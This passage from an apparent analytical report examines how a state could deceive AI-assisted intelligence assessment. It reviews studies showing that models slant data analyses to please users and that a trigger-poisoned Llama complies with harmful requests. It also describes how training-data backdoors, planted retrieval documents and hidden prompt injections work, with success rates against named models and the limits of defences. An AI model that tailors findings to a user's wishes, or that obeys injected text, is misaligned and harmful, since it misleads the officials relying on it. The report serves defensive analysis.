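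People, like language models, find repeated statements more believable. Repetition could badly affect a system that retrieves documents, because the system may find one planted story on five web pages. Instructing the models to ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough. Further training of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, together with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Schuster and colleagues had the models answer without step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason first might do better.

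*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by grouping records that depend on the same source before the model writes anything. The method needs labels showing which records these are, so it would help with three reports from one telephone exchange if Tovland knew that they shared a channel.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared several such cues in one experiment with 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol, which is a generation newer than any OpenAI model in the other tests. The researchers gave each model conflicting accounts from two sources, one of which had been right more often in the past. They asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, which account it supported. Then they swapped the two records. If the model relied on past accuracy, its choice of account should have switched too. They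 also varied the order of the reports and whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
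| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |

Each effect is the percentage-point change in how often a model chose a given account. All seven models could identify the source with the better record, but they ranged from always following it (GPT-6 Sol) to never following it (Qwen3.8-27B). The order of the reports, which is no evidence of their truth, strongly affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices and had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's.

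A deceiver would want to know which model its rival uses. Karsia might do best against GPT-6 Sol by building up a source with true reports, as the British did with Garbo, but might do better against GPT-5.4 by making its reports appear to have separate origins. A state that changes its AI supplier, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Claude, may therefore change which deceptions work against it. GPT-6 Sol's low score for independence calls for some caution because the experiment varied independence and past accuracy together. If past accuracy determined the model's answer in every disagreement, independence could not have affected the result.

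Tovland could also adjust these habits in its own copy of a model. A written rule about how to weigh evidence raised reliance on past accuracy by 39 and 47 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, compared with supplying the same evidence as a structured record.

When a trusted check settled the disputed fact, every model in the table chose correctly at least 96% of the time. As with the U-2 photographs of Cuba, good evidence that the rival could not control largely removed the need to decide whom to believe.

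### Pressure from the person asking

A model can slant a report to suit its user even though it has no career to protect. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave models invented hospital prices and asked whether mergers had raised them. They knew the answer because they had generated the data. Prices rose 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in the other three, an average of about 4.2%.

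They tested fourteen models, which could all run code to analyse the data:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash
- xAI's Grok-4 and Grok-4 Fast

Only the wording of the request put pressure on the model, and the data were the same each time. A neutral version asked the model to determine whether hospitals raised prices after merging. A second began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and a third asked the model to show that they did not. Allen and Peterson ran each version 30 times per model, or 15 times for each of Google's, and repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops.

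The models that came closest to the truth under the neutral wording often changed their estimates most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson suggest that an analyst who knows many defensible methods has more ways to reach the desired answer, and that a model good at interpreting requests may also detect which answer the user hopes for.

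One less worrying explanation is that "I want to show" can sound like a request for the best available case, which a lawyer would supply without believing it. Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present its findings sympathetically without changing its estimates. Their measure of stability may make weak models look better than they are, because a model that gets the answer wrong for unrelated reasons can give much the same wrong answer under every wording.

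The experiment used no false evidence, but it shows how a deception could spread within a government. Suppose Karsia's decoys convince Tovland's defence minister, who then asks the staff for material showing that the attack will come from the north. A model that slants its answer to fit the request could use genuine data to support the false story. KGB headquarters made similar requests of its own officers under RYAN. Tovland could guard against this by wording the same question neutrally, in favour of the claim and against it, and comparing the answers, as Allen and Peterson recommend.

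### Whether better models and better reasoning help

In an older experiment, by contrast, more capable models resisted deception slightly better. For *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had models write more than 10,000 misleading explanations of exam answers. GPT-3.5 judged nearly 70% of answers correctly without the explanations but only about 20% after reading them, when guessing would have scored 50%. Three sizes of Llama-2 were also badly misled.

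Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5's belief rose by about 120%, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's, and conclude that sophistication gives no protection. Their results can also be read more favorably to GPT-5, because its final score was lower than GPT-3.5-turbo's at every level of difficulty and its belief rose more because it had started lower. An official can use the final score to judge how often the system will be wrong and the rise to judge how much a deceiver can change its belief.

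The same problem affects the paper's claim that larger models are more easily misled. Qwen2.5-72B's final scores were 4.8% higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-32B's, but it was also more inclined to believe the claims before it saw any evidence. On the hardest claims, the evidence moved the larger model's scores by 1.3 points and the smaller model's by 1.8.

The clearest evidence about the effect of reasoning comes from Qwen-turbo, which Wan and colleagues ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The two versions scored almost the same when given no evidence or only crude first drafts of it. After three rounds of refinement, the reasoning version's belief was 23.1% higher on average. Reasoning therefore made the model more credulous only when the false evidence looked good. Wan and colleagues think that reasoning models are trained to build on the premises they receive and so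 favour a coherent story over an accurate one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model and they did not test it.

Whether reasoning helps a model detect a false report probably depends on what could expose the lie. If the report contains an impossible margin of error or a date that does not fit, reasoning can reveal the fraud, though Pradhan and Goley found that models seldom did this unprompted. If the report is consistent and only outside information could refute it, further reasoning may just make it more convincing. None of these tests let a model look for more evidence, so they don't show how a system that could request a new satellite image would perform.

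### Warnings about deceptive intent

Refined evidence is so hard to refute that Wan and colleagues propose examining its purpose instead. A second model reads the claim and the evidence, explains how the evidence might change people's beliefs, and places a warning before the evidence. The first model then reads the warning and the evidence.

The warnings reduced belief in every model tested. GPT-5's mean belief in the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with warnings written by GPT-4.1, to 3.37 with warnings by GPT-5 and to 3.51 with warnings by Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may explain why its warnings worked best, and Tovland could not expect to have Karsia's own model write its warnings. Even with GPT-4.1's warnings, GPT-5 rejected only 64% of the hardest claims, compared with 95% when it saw no evidence. Belief fell most in the reasoning version of Qwen-turbo,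 from 4.05 to 2.71, so reasoning also seems to strengthen the effect of a good warning.

The method has a serious gap because Wan and colleagues tried the warnings only on false claims. They instructed the second model to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, but honest evidence for a true claim also implies this. The same warnings might therefore have reduced belief in true claims by just as much. A warning on every supporting report would not help Tovland decide which reports Karsia had planted.

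Pradhan and Goley included valid evidence when they tested instructions to be more careful. A general request to think critically made little difference. Telling models to check whether the statistics were consistent reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible figures by 0.24 and on valid ones by 0.05. For Sonnet 4.5 the reductions were 0.15 and 0.17, so it relied less on both kinds without distinguishing better between them. A checklist naming the exact flaws made Qwen 32B rely more on both. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh on Opus 4.5, whose reliance fell far more for the impossible figures than for the valid ones, but no model singled out the impossible figures without also relying less on valid ones or failing to respond.

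In a crisis, that lost trust could produce a missed warning, as suspicion of disinformation helped to do in Moscow in 1941.

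## Tests of poisoned data and hidden instructions

In the tests of false evidence, researchers gave false reports directly to models that nobody had tampered with. A rival can also poison a model's training data before a crisis, plant documents for its search tool to find, or hide instructions in the text it reads. All three methods have worked in experiments. Planted documents and hidden instructions are better established as threats to a crisis assessment, because the main study of poisoned training data tested only simple effects, such as making a model write gibberish.

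### How a model learns a trigger

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the words that actually came next more likely. If a few hundred documents contain the same odd phrase and all continue in the same abnormal way, the model will learn to continue that way after the phrase. Because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, training on the rest of the collection doesn't undo this behavior, and learning it has little effect on how the model handles ordinary text. The model now has a *backdoor*, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains the phrase, known as the *trigger*. Tovland could test such a model for months and find nothing wrong unless a tester happened to include the trigger.

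*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger ones more text, as developers do. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish in response to a trigger.

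At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about one part in 600,000 of its training text.

The pattern also held when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. It held again during *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. In the fine-tuning tests, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and phrases similar to the trigger rarely set off the behaviour.

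These results fall far short of showing that poisoned data can corrupt a crisis assessment. If Tovland's system started writing gibberish on the day of an attack, Tovland would lose a tool but would not believe anything false. To mislead Tovland, the trigger would have to make the model describe a real mobilisation as an exercise, in fluent prose. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In their German-switching test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

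Getting text into a training collection can be cheap. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys a lapsed address controls what later users download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, puts the cost of effective poisoning by this route at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. But Karsia's text would also have to survive the developer's filters, and Tovland would have to choose that developer's model. Karsia would then have to get the trigger into the material that the model reads during the crisis.

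### Why a few planted documents can dominate a search

Training text collected last year can't cover this week's crisis, so a situation-assessment system has to look things up. A typical search tool turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its subject matter, does the same with the question, and ranks the documents by how closely the two lists match. The language model reads only the top few. Suppose Karsia planted five of the five million documents in Tovland's archive, and the tool passes on the ten closest matches. If Karsia wrote its documents around the question that Tovland's staff later ask, those five could make up half of what the model reads.

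*PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early demonstration, reported that adding five malicious texts per question to a database of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The attacker chose each question in advance and wrote the texts for it. But Tovland's staff may ask something that Karsia did not expect, and newer systems break one question into many searches.

These newer systems, called *research agents*, plan an investigation, run searches, read the results and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 100 research tasks to test whether this extra reading exposes false documents. For each task, they invented a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it, attributed to invented institutions. They added these documents to the pool that the agents searched, then counted how many final reports endorsed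 the false conclusion. The table gives averages over two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models.

| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No false document | 0% |
| One false document | 54.7% |
| Three false documents | 61.0% |
| Five false documents | 58.3% |
| Introduced before the research began | 40.5% |
| Introduced during the research | 44.2% |
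| Introduced just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |
| In the style of a research paper | 61.0% |
| In the style of a social media post | 37.5% |

The zero in the top row is unsurprising, since an agent was unlikely to invent the same false conclusion by itself. The effect of timing is more informative, because later research can counter a document that arrives early, but the agent does no more research after one that arrives just before the writing stage. Tovland's staff would recreate that worst case if they added late reports to a nearly finished assessment.

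A document's position in the search results hardly affected adoption, which was 66.2% when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. Karsia would therefore need to get its article into the results, but not necessarily at the top.

Before the experiment, five models with access to a search engine, including the three that ran the agents, checked each document separately. Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. Models could therefore spot the problem in a focused check and then miss it while combining sources, as with the impossible margins of error that Pradhan and Goley planted. The selection also meant that a search could refute every lie in the test, unlike a false claim about what Karsia's leaders intend to do next week.

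The experiment measures what happens once the agent can access a false claim, but not how hard it is to plant one. Like the experiment by Wan and colleagues, it has no true claims for comparison.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The rate was only 8% for documents attributed to low-status institutions. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files, which may have made Gemini more likely to accept them than if it had found them online.

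An attacker may not need to guess the question an agent will be asked. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that many different questions lead agents to the same user-written pages. A short text added to one popular page could make agents promote the attacker's choice in answer to a range of questions on topics such as investments, antivirus software or restaurants. *FORGE* (2026) describes how early evidence can change a research agent's plan, so that one planted document leads it to others. This seems to conflict with the low figures for early documents in the table, but the two findings are compatible if an early document matters mainly when there is more planted material for the agent to find later.

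### Why a model may obey what it reads

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved web pages as one long sequence of text, and it predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the American standards agency NIST, traces many of the weaknesses of language models to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text supplied as data as if it were a command.

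Developers can mark where each part of a model's input begins and train the model to give their rules priority over text from a web page. But the model learns only a tendency to follow that priority, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

People and machines differ unusually clearly in how they respond to hidden instructions. A human analyst would not see white text on a white page, and an analyst who noticed an instruction in a foreign article to regard ship movements as routine would wonder who had put it there. A model can read the hidden text and follow the instruction. Karsia wanted to cause incorrect summaries and suppress chosen sources, both of which Vassilev and colleagues list among the effects that researchers have demonstrated.

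### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition to test AI models, together with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an injection usually had to cause a specified harmful act and leave no sign of it in the answer that the user saw. In one scenario, the injection had to make an email assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary, which is close to what Karsia wanted done with the ships.

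Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, since they could read the conversation before the injection and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Even a low attack success rate gives Tovland little protection if Karsia can test many versions of an attack on a practice copy, though attacks that work on the copy might fail on the real system. Some attack strategies worked across several families of models, but the organisers also released 95 attacks that had fooled Alibaba's Qwen model and none of the closed commercial models.

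Other tests found higher rates. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models long computing tasks and hid instructions in the files and program output they would encounter. The injections succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. That average is a poor guide to a system a government might buy, because the 19 include small or old models such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks also aimed at sabotage and theft, such as copying out a secret key, rather than at a false assessment.

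*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) is closer to intelligence work because its injections alter how the model does its assigned task. Their success rates ranged from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. The models still completed about 80% to 90% of their tasks under attack, so a user would often have received finished work with no obvious sign of tampering.

Defences worked better against some injections than others. *Spotlighting*, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, barely helped against task tampering. DeepSeek V3.1's failure rate fell from 23.2% to 22.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 11.1% to 8.1%, and the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not fall. Nguyen and colleagues cut the success rate of injections on especially difficult cases from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding warnings to the model's instructions, though some models then did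 their legitimate work less well. Separate programs that screen text for danger left the rate at about 44%. Warnings may work better against an order to steal a key than against a suggestion about how to weigh evidence, which would make them less useful for crisis assessment. No experiment has compared the two under the same warning.

Checks outside the model can be much stronger when their designers know what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets. The strongest defences that relied on the model lasted 247 to 277 rounds before failing, while a filter on the output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Tovland could use such a filter to stop a password from leaking, but to filter out false conclusions it would already have to know which ones were false.

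### Access, timing and the chance of discovery

The methods differ in what they require of the attacker. The entries below are mostly inferences from how each method works, because the experiments did not run for months or involve staff looking for intruders.

| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned reference documents | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into the developer's training collection | A place in the archive or on the web where the system searches | Any text that the model reads |
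| Time ahead of the crisis | Before training, perhaps years | Days or less, if the system searches the live web | Days or less, as for documents |
| How long it lasts | In every copy, until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Until someone removes the document and the reports that relied on it | While the text is in front of the model, though its summary may remain on file |
| Chance of discovery | Low until the trigger appears | Moderate, since anyone can read the document but may take the lie for a mistake | High if someone inspects the raw text, low if everyone reads only the summary |

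Poisoning training data is the hardest method to use for a particular crisis. Karsia must guess years ahead which model Tovland will choose and what the dispute will be about, and a change of supplier like the Pentagon's in 2026 could waste the work. Hidden instructions can fit the crisis exactly, but they are incriminating, because white text addressed to a language model has few innocent explanations, whereas a false article might be an honest error. If Tovland's staff had found Karsia's instruction about the southern ships, they would have known to look for those ships.

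Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoned reference documents as a form of prompt injection because both require control over material that the system reads. The difference between false documents and hidden instructions still matters to a defender, because a tool that removes every instruction will leave a false document untouched.

### Reaching a classified network

Poisoned training data can affect even a system isolated from the internet, because developers train models on public text and governments then install the finished product. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that bad data can also compromise any later model built on the first one. Further training on secret files may not help. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning and safety training. In those experiments, however, the attacker had supplied the whole model, which is a much greater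 advantage than slipping documents into its training data.

A planted web page gets onto a classified network only if somebody imports it, either whole or through a report that quotes it. But Tovland intercepts messages that Karsia writes and takes them straight to its classified analysts, so a hidden instruction in one of them could reach the secret system without passing through any open-source feed. None of the experiments used intercepts, and poor reception or translation might destroy an injection that depended on exact wording.

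Isolation blocks some attacks. An isolated system cannot follow an instruction to send secrets out, and Karsia cannot see the system's replies and use them to improve its text. But an instruction that only changes a summary can still work, because it needs no outgoing connection. Tools that monitor news sites and social media are the most exposed, since Karsia can post there and may be able to test its text on a similar public tool.

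### Official guidance and its gaps

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that organisations take data from authoritative sources and record its provenance in a digitally signed log that nobody can rewrite. They also recommend attaching a *hash* to each file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if someone alters the file. These recommendations are advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies and the owners of national security systems to review them.

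A hash would show whether an intruder had altered a document in Tovland's archive. Karsia's article would pass this check because it was false when it was published and nobody has changed it since. The log is more useful after someone exposes the article, because Tovland could then use it to find every assessment that had relied on the article.

Some of the agencies' other advice is weaker against a state. They suggest trusting text gathered automatically from the web only if it appears on many websites, but state-linked networks that publish articles for chatbots to absorb could easily meet that test. The agencies also suggest adding enough clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a twentyfold increase in clean text made no difference to the poison's effect, although training on clean data after the poisoned examples did weaken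 it.

For systems already in use, the agencies treat gradual change in performance as probably natural and abrupt change as a likely sign of attack. Under this rule, they would mistake the gradual effect of eight years of Karsian exercises staged to look harmless for natural change. They would also miss a backdoor, which doesn't affect performance until its trigger appears.

Tovland could restrict its system to a vetted collection, but it might lose useful information. Zhang and colleagues studied an attack on popular web pages and found that excluding user-written pages blocked it but made the agents' reports worse. Simple anomaly-detection tools did not reliably identify the poisoned text. In a crisis, residents' posts may be the earliest evidence of a convoy, so excluding them could cause Tovland to miss a warning. Tovland could run the system twice, once on vetted material and once on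 everything, and have an officer examine any conclusion that appears only in the second run.

Asking a model to check its sources helps less if it checks them against the same pool of documents. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, an instruction to verify its evidence and a second agent that checked the finished report. Without either defence, 60% to 76% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 62% with both. One model did worse with both defences than with either alone, and the researchers suspect that the checking agent had found the false documents again and accepted them as accurate.

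Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not offer full protection, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that injections will sometimes succeed. One option is to use several models with different permissions that exchange information only in a fixed format. In Tovland, one model might read web pages and fill in a form with the source, date, place, unit and reported event, while another wrote the assessment from the forms without seeing the pages. If the program accepted only short factual entries, it would exclude Karsia's order about the southern ships but still admit its claim that the missile brigade goes north only before a strike.

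## Experiments on people judging evidence, alone and with AI advice

Karsia's claim about the missile brigade would pass through the fixed form and reach an officer, who would have to decide whether to believe it. Psychologists have measured how well people judge what is real or true, mostly using strangers' lies and synthetic faces instead of intelligence reports. Without help, people do little better than guessing. Future army officers seldom followed a machine's wrong advice in an experiment where they could check it against a picture. In a crisis, though, the available evidence may not reveal the error.

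### Detecting lies

The best-known figures come from *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time, with no special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

At those rates, a judge's suspicion is very weak evidence of a lie. The judges labeled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, so a lie was only 1.2 times as likely as a truth to be called one. If Karsia had planted 5% of the reports reaching Tovland, a report that such a judge rejected would have about a 6% chance of being planted, and the judge would also have rejected 39% of the genuine reports.

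The overall score also depends on what share of the statements are lies. Experimenters usually set it at half, a convention that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using Bond and DePaulo's data. Because judges tend to believe what they hear, the same judges would be right 60% of the time if only 5% of the statements were lies, even though they would be no better at spotting lies.

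Experience seems to help people little in detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo examined individual judges and found that those with professional experience did no better than those without it. The best judges scored about 75%, no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) pooled 18 samples in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* and found almost no correlation (0.04) between judges' confidence and their accuracy. More confident judges were more inclined to believe the speaker, whether or not the speaker was lying.

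These experiments measure quick impressions, so 54% is a fair estimate of the accuracy of an officer's hunch about a source, but not of a full investigation. An intelligence staff can spend days comparing an agent's story with other sources, which is how the Americans settled the question of Cuba.

### Recognising synthetic media

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. An earlier version of the paper, *As good as chance*, gives these results for people without special help:

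| Medium | Accuracy | Range of uncertainty | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Every range includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from almost the same figure. They reviewed 36 studies of faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an average of 56.1%, which was statistically distinguishable from chance. The two reviews disagree about statistical certainty, but performance at either level would be a weak safeguard in a crisis.

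Results vary widely around these averages. In *Warning*, a study of synthetic speech in English and Mandarin, listeners identified 73% of the fake clips but also called 32% of the genuine ones fake. When they heard a pair of clips and had to pick the fake, they were right 86% of the time, but Tovland will seldom have a genuine version of a fabricated message to compare it with. Old results can also become too optimistic as generators improve. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found fake speeches harder to identify when the voice came from the latest speech software than when an actor had recorded it.

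People probably spot fakes much better when they know there may be one. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who watched videos without being told to look for fakes later identified them with 51% accuracy. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Groh and others that used the same collection of videos, where people who knew what to look for scored 66%. The two studies recruited different people, so the 15-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the warning. An officer who comes across the truck driver's video among ordinary posts is closer to the first group.

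Wanting to do well may not help people detect deepfakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes a video experiment in which overall accuracy was 57.6%, and neither a cash reward nor a text about the harm deepfakes can do raised it. People also have trouble telling when they have been fooled. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) judged 79% of real videos and 72% of fakes correctly, but were equally confident about both.

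Training and technical aids produced modest gains. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% in experiments that gave people feedback, AI support or versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces. Some of this improvement may be specific to the test. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% over two sets of 40 videos, as participants saw the right answer after each one. But the second set repeated videos from the first, so participants may have remembered some of the answers.

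Most of this research uses faces and voices. The video of launchers on the northern highway might contain neither, so an analyst would look at the road, the weather and the markings on the vehicles. The studies also do not test planted signals such as the inflatable launchers.

### People and machines on the same material

In direct comparisons, automated detectors have sometimes done better than people at spotting fakes and sometimes worse. In the first experiment of *Is this real?*, a neural network trained to recognise synthetic faces was highly accurate on images that people classified at close to chance level. People, unlike the network, were also biased towards calling faces real. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people beat the automated detectors on videos. About 99% of the videos they flagged were fake, though they missed 29% of the fakes. *Human Performance in Deepfake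 Detection*, a review of 40 studies, also found both outcomes.

One likely reason is that detectors struggle with unfamiliar kinds of fake. People and detectors also rely on different features, so combining them can help. *Diverse Misinformation* cites an experiment by Groh and others in which people scored 66% alone, the detector scored 65%, and people who could see the detector's answer scored 73%. But *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that a misleading answer from the model can push people towards the wrong decision. If Karsia had tested its video against public detectors, a detector's answer might falsely reassure the officer.

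All the machines in these comparisons were programs built to find traces of forgery. None of the experiments gave people and a language model the same false reports, so we cannot tell from them whether a person or a model would write the better assessment of Karsia. Wan and colleagues came closest to this by having specialists read their invented evidence, but the specialists' task differed from the models'. A fair test would give analysts and models the same crisis file, with and without the planted items, and would include both true and false warnings.

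### Trained analysts and the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence services try to improve on intuition with formal methods, and a 2004 American law required analysts to use them. One of the most widely taught is Heuer's *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the items of evidence as rows, then scores how consistent each item is with each explanation, typically from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative scores and takes the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely. An explanation with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore totals −2 and ranks below one with scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, which totals −1.

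This rule should offer some protection against deception. Karsia's four planted items all support a strike from the north, and under the method ten more would add nothing to that explanation's score. But Karsia could plant evidence against the true explanation, such as an order sending its landing ships to a repair yard. Analysts also can't use the table to identify a deception that nobody has listed as a possible explanation.

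In the most direct test, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was, and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it. Combining the figures correctly gave a 46% chance for one tribe and 31% for the next most likely. Of the analysts using the method, 36% made the right tribe their first choice, compared with 33% of the others and the 25% expected from guessing.

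The method seems to have drawn attention away from the starting probabilities. Only 3 of the 25 analysts who used it took account of how common each tribe was, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not. Nine of those who used it reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. However, only five followed the rule of counting only contrary evidence, so the experiment tested the method as recently trained analysts practise it. With 50 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

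Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities the same 50 analysts assigned to the tribes. The analysts who used the method were better at rating how useful each item was, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, cutting the average error by 61%. Averaging would do little, however, against a deception that misled all the analysts in the same direction.

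*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using the method treated two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the mistake. A table with one row per report invites the same mistake with the three reports that came through a single telephone exchange, because three copies of one rumour fill three rows. Language models also tend to give repeated claims too much weight, so a human reviewer with a standard form may not correct their error.

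Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment was closer to real intelligence work because the evidence varied in quality. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects belonged to a gang, using background checks and informants with official-style grades for reliability. The method did not improve their performance on any of several tests of consistent reasoning. Both groups also changed their minds less than their own ratings of the evidence implied they should.

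In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested 62 Dutch military analysts and found that most did not favour evidence for a preferred explanation and did respond to differences in credibility. Mandel and Karvetski describe an experiment by Mandel in which only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the explanation they had rated more probable. After brief training in probability, 83% did.

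None of these experiments exposed working intelligence staff to a realistic deception. The British analysts read that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so they would not need to worry about false information. The results show how analysts combine evidence they can trust, or evidence whose reliability someone has already graded. In a crisis, Karsia would try to influence those grades.

### Checking a machine's advice

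Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, have run the main experiments on how people respond to AI advice in a military task. The first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft in partly obscured pictures.

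In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

People's tendency to change their answer after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the least background switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with a little more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But they counted switches after any advice, right or wrong, so the fall to 16% might partly reflect people ignoring good advice. Few people were at the top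 of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully.

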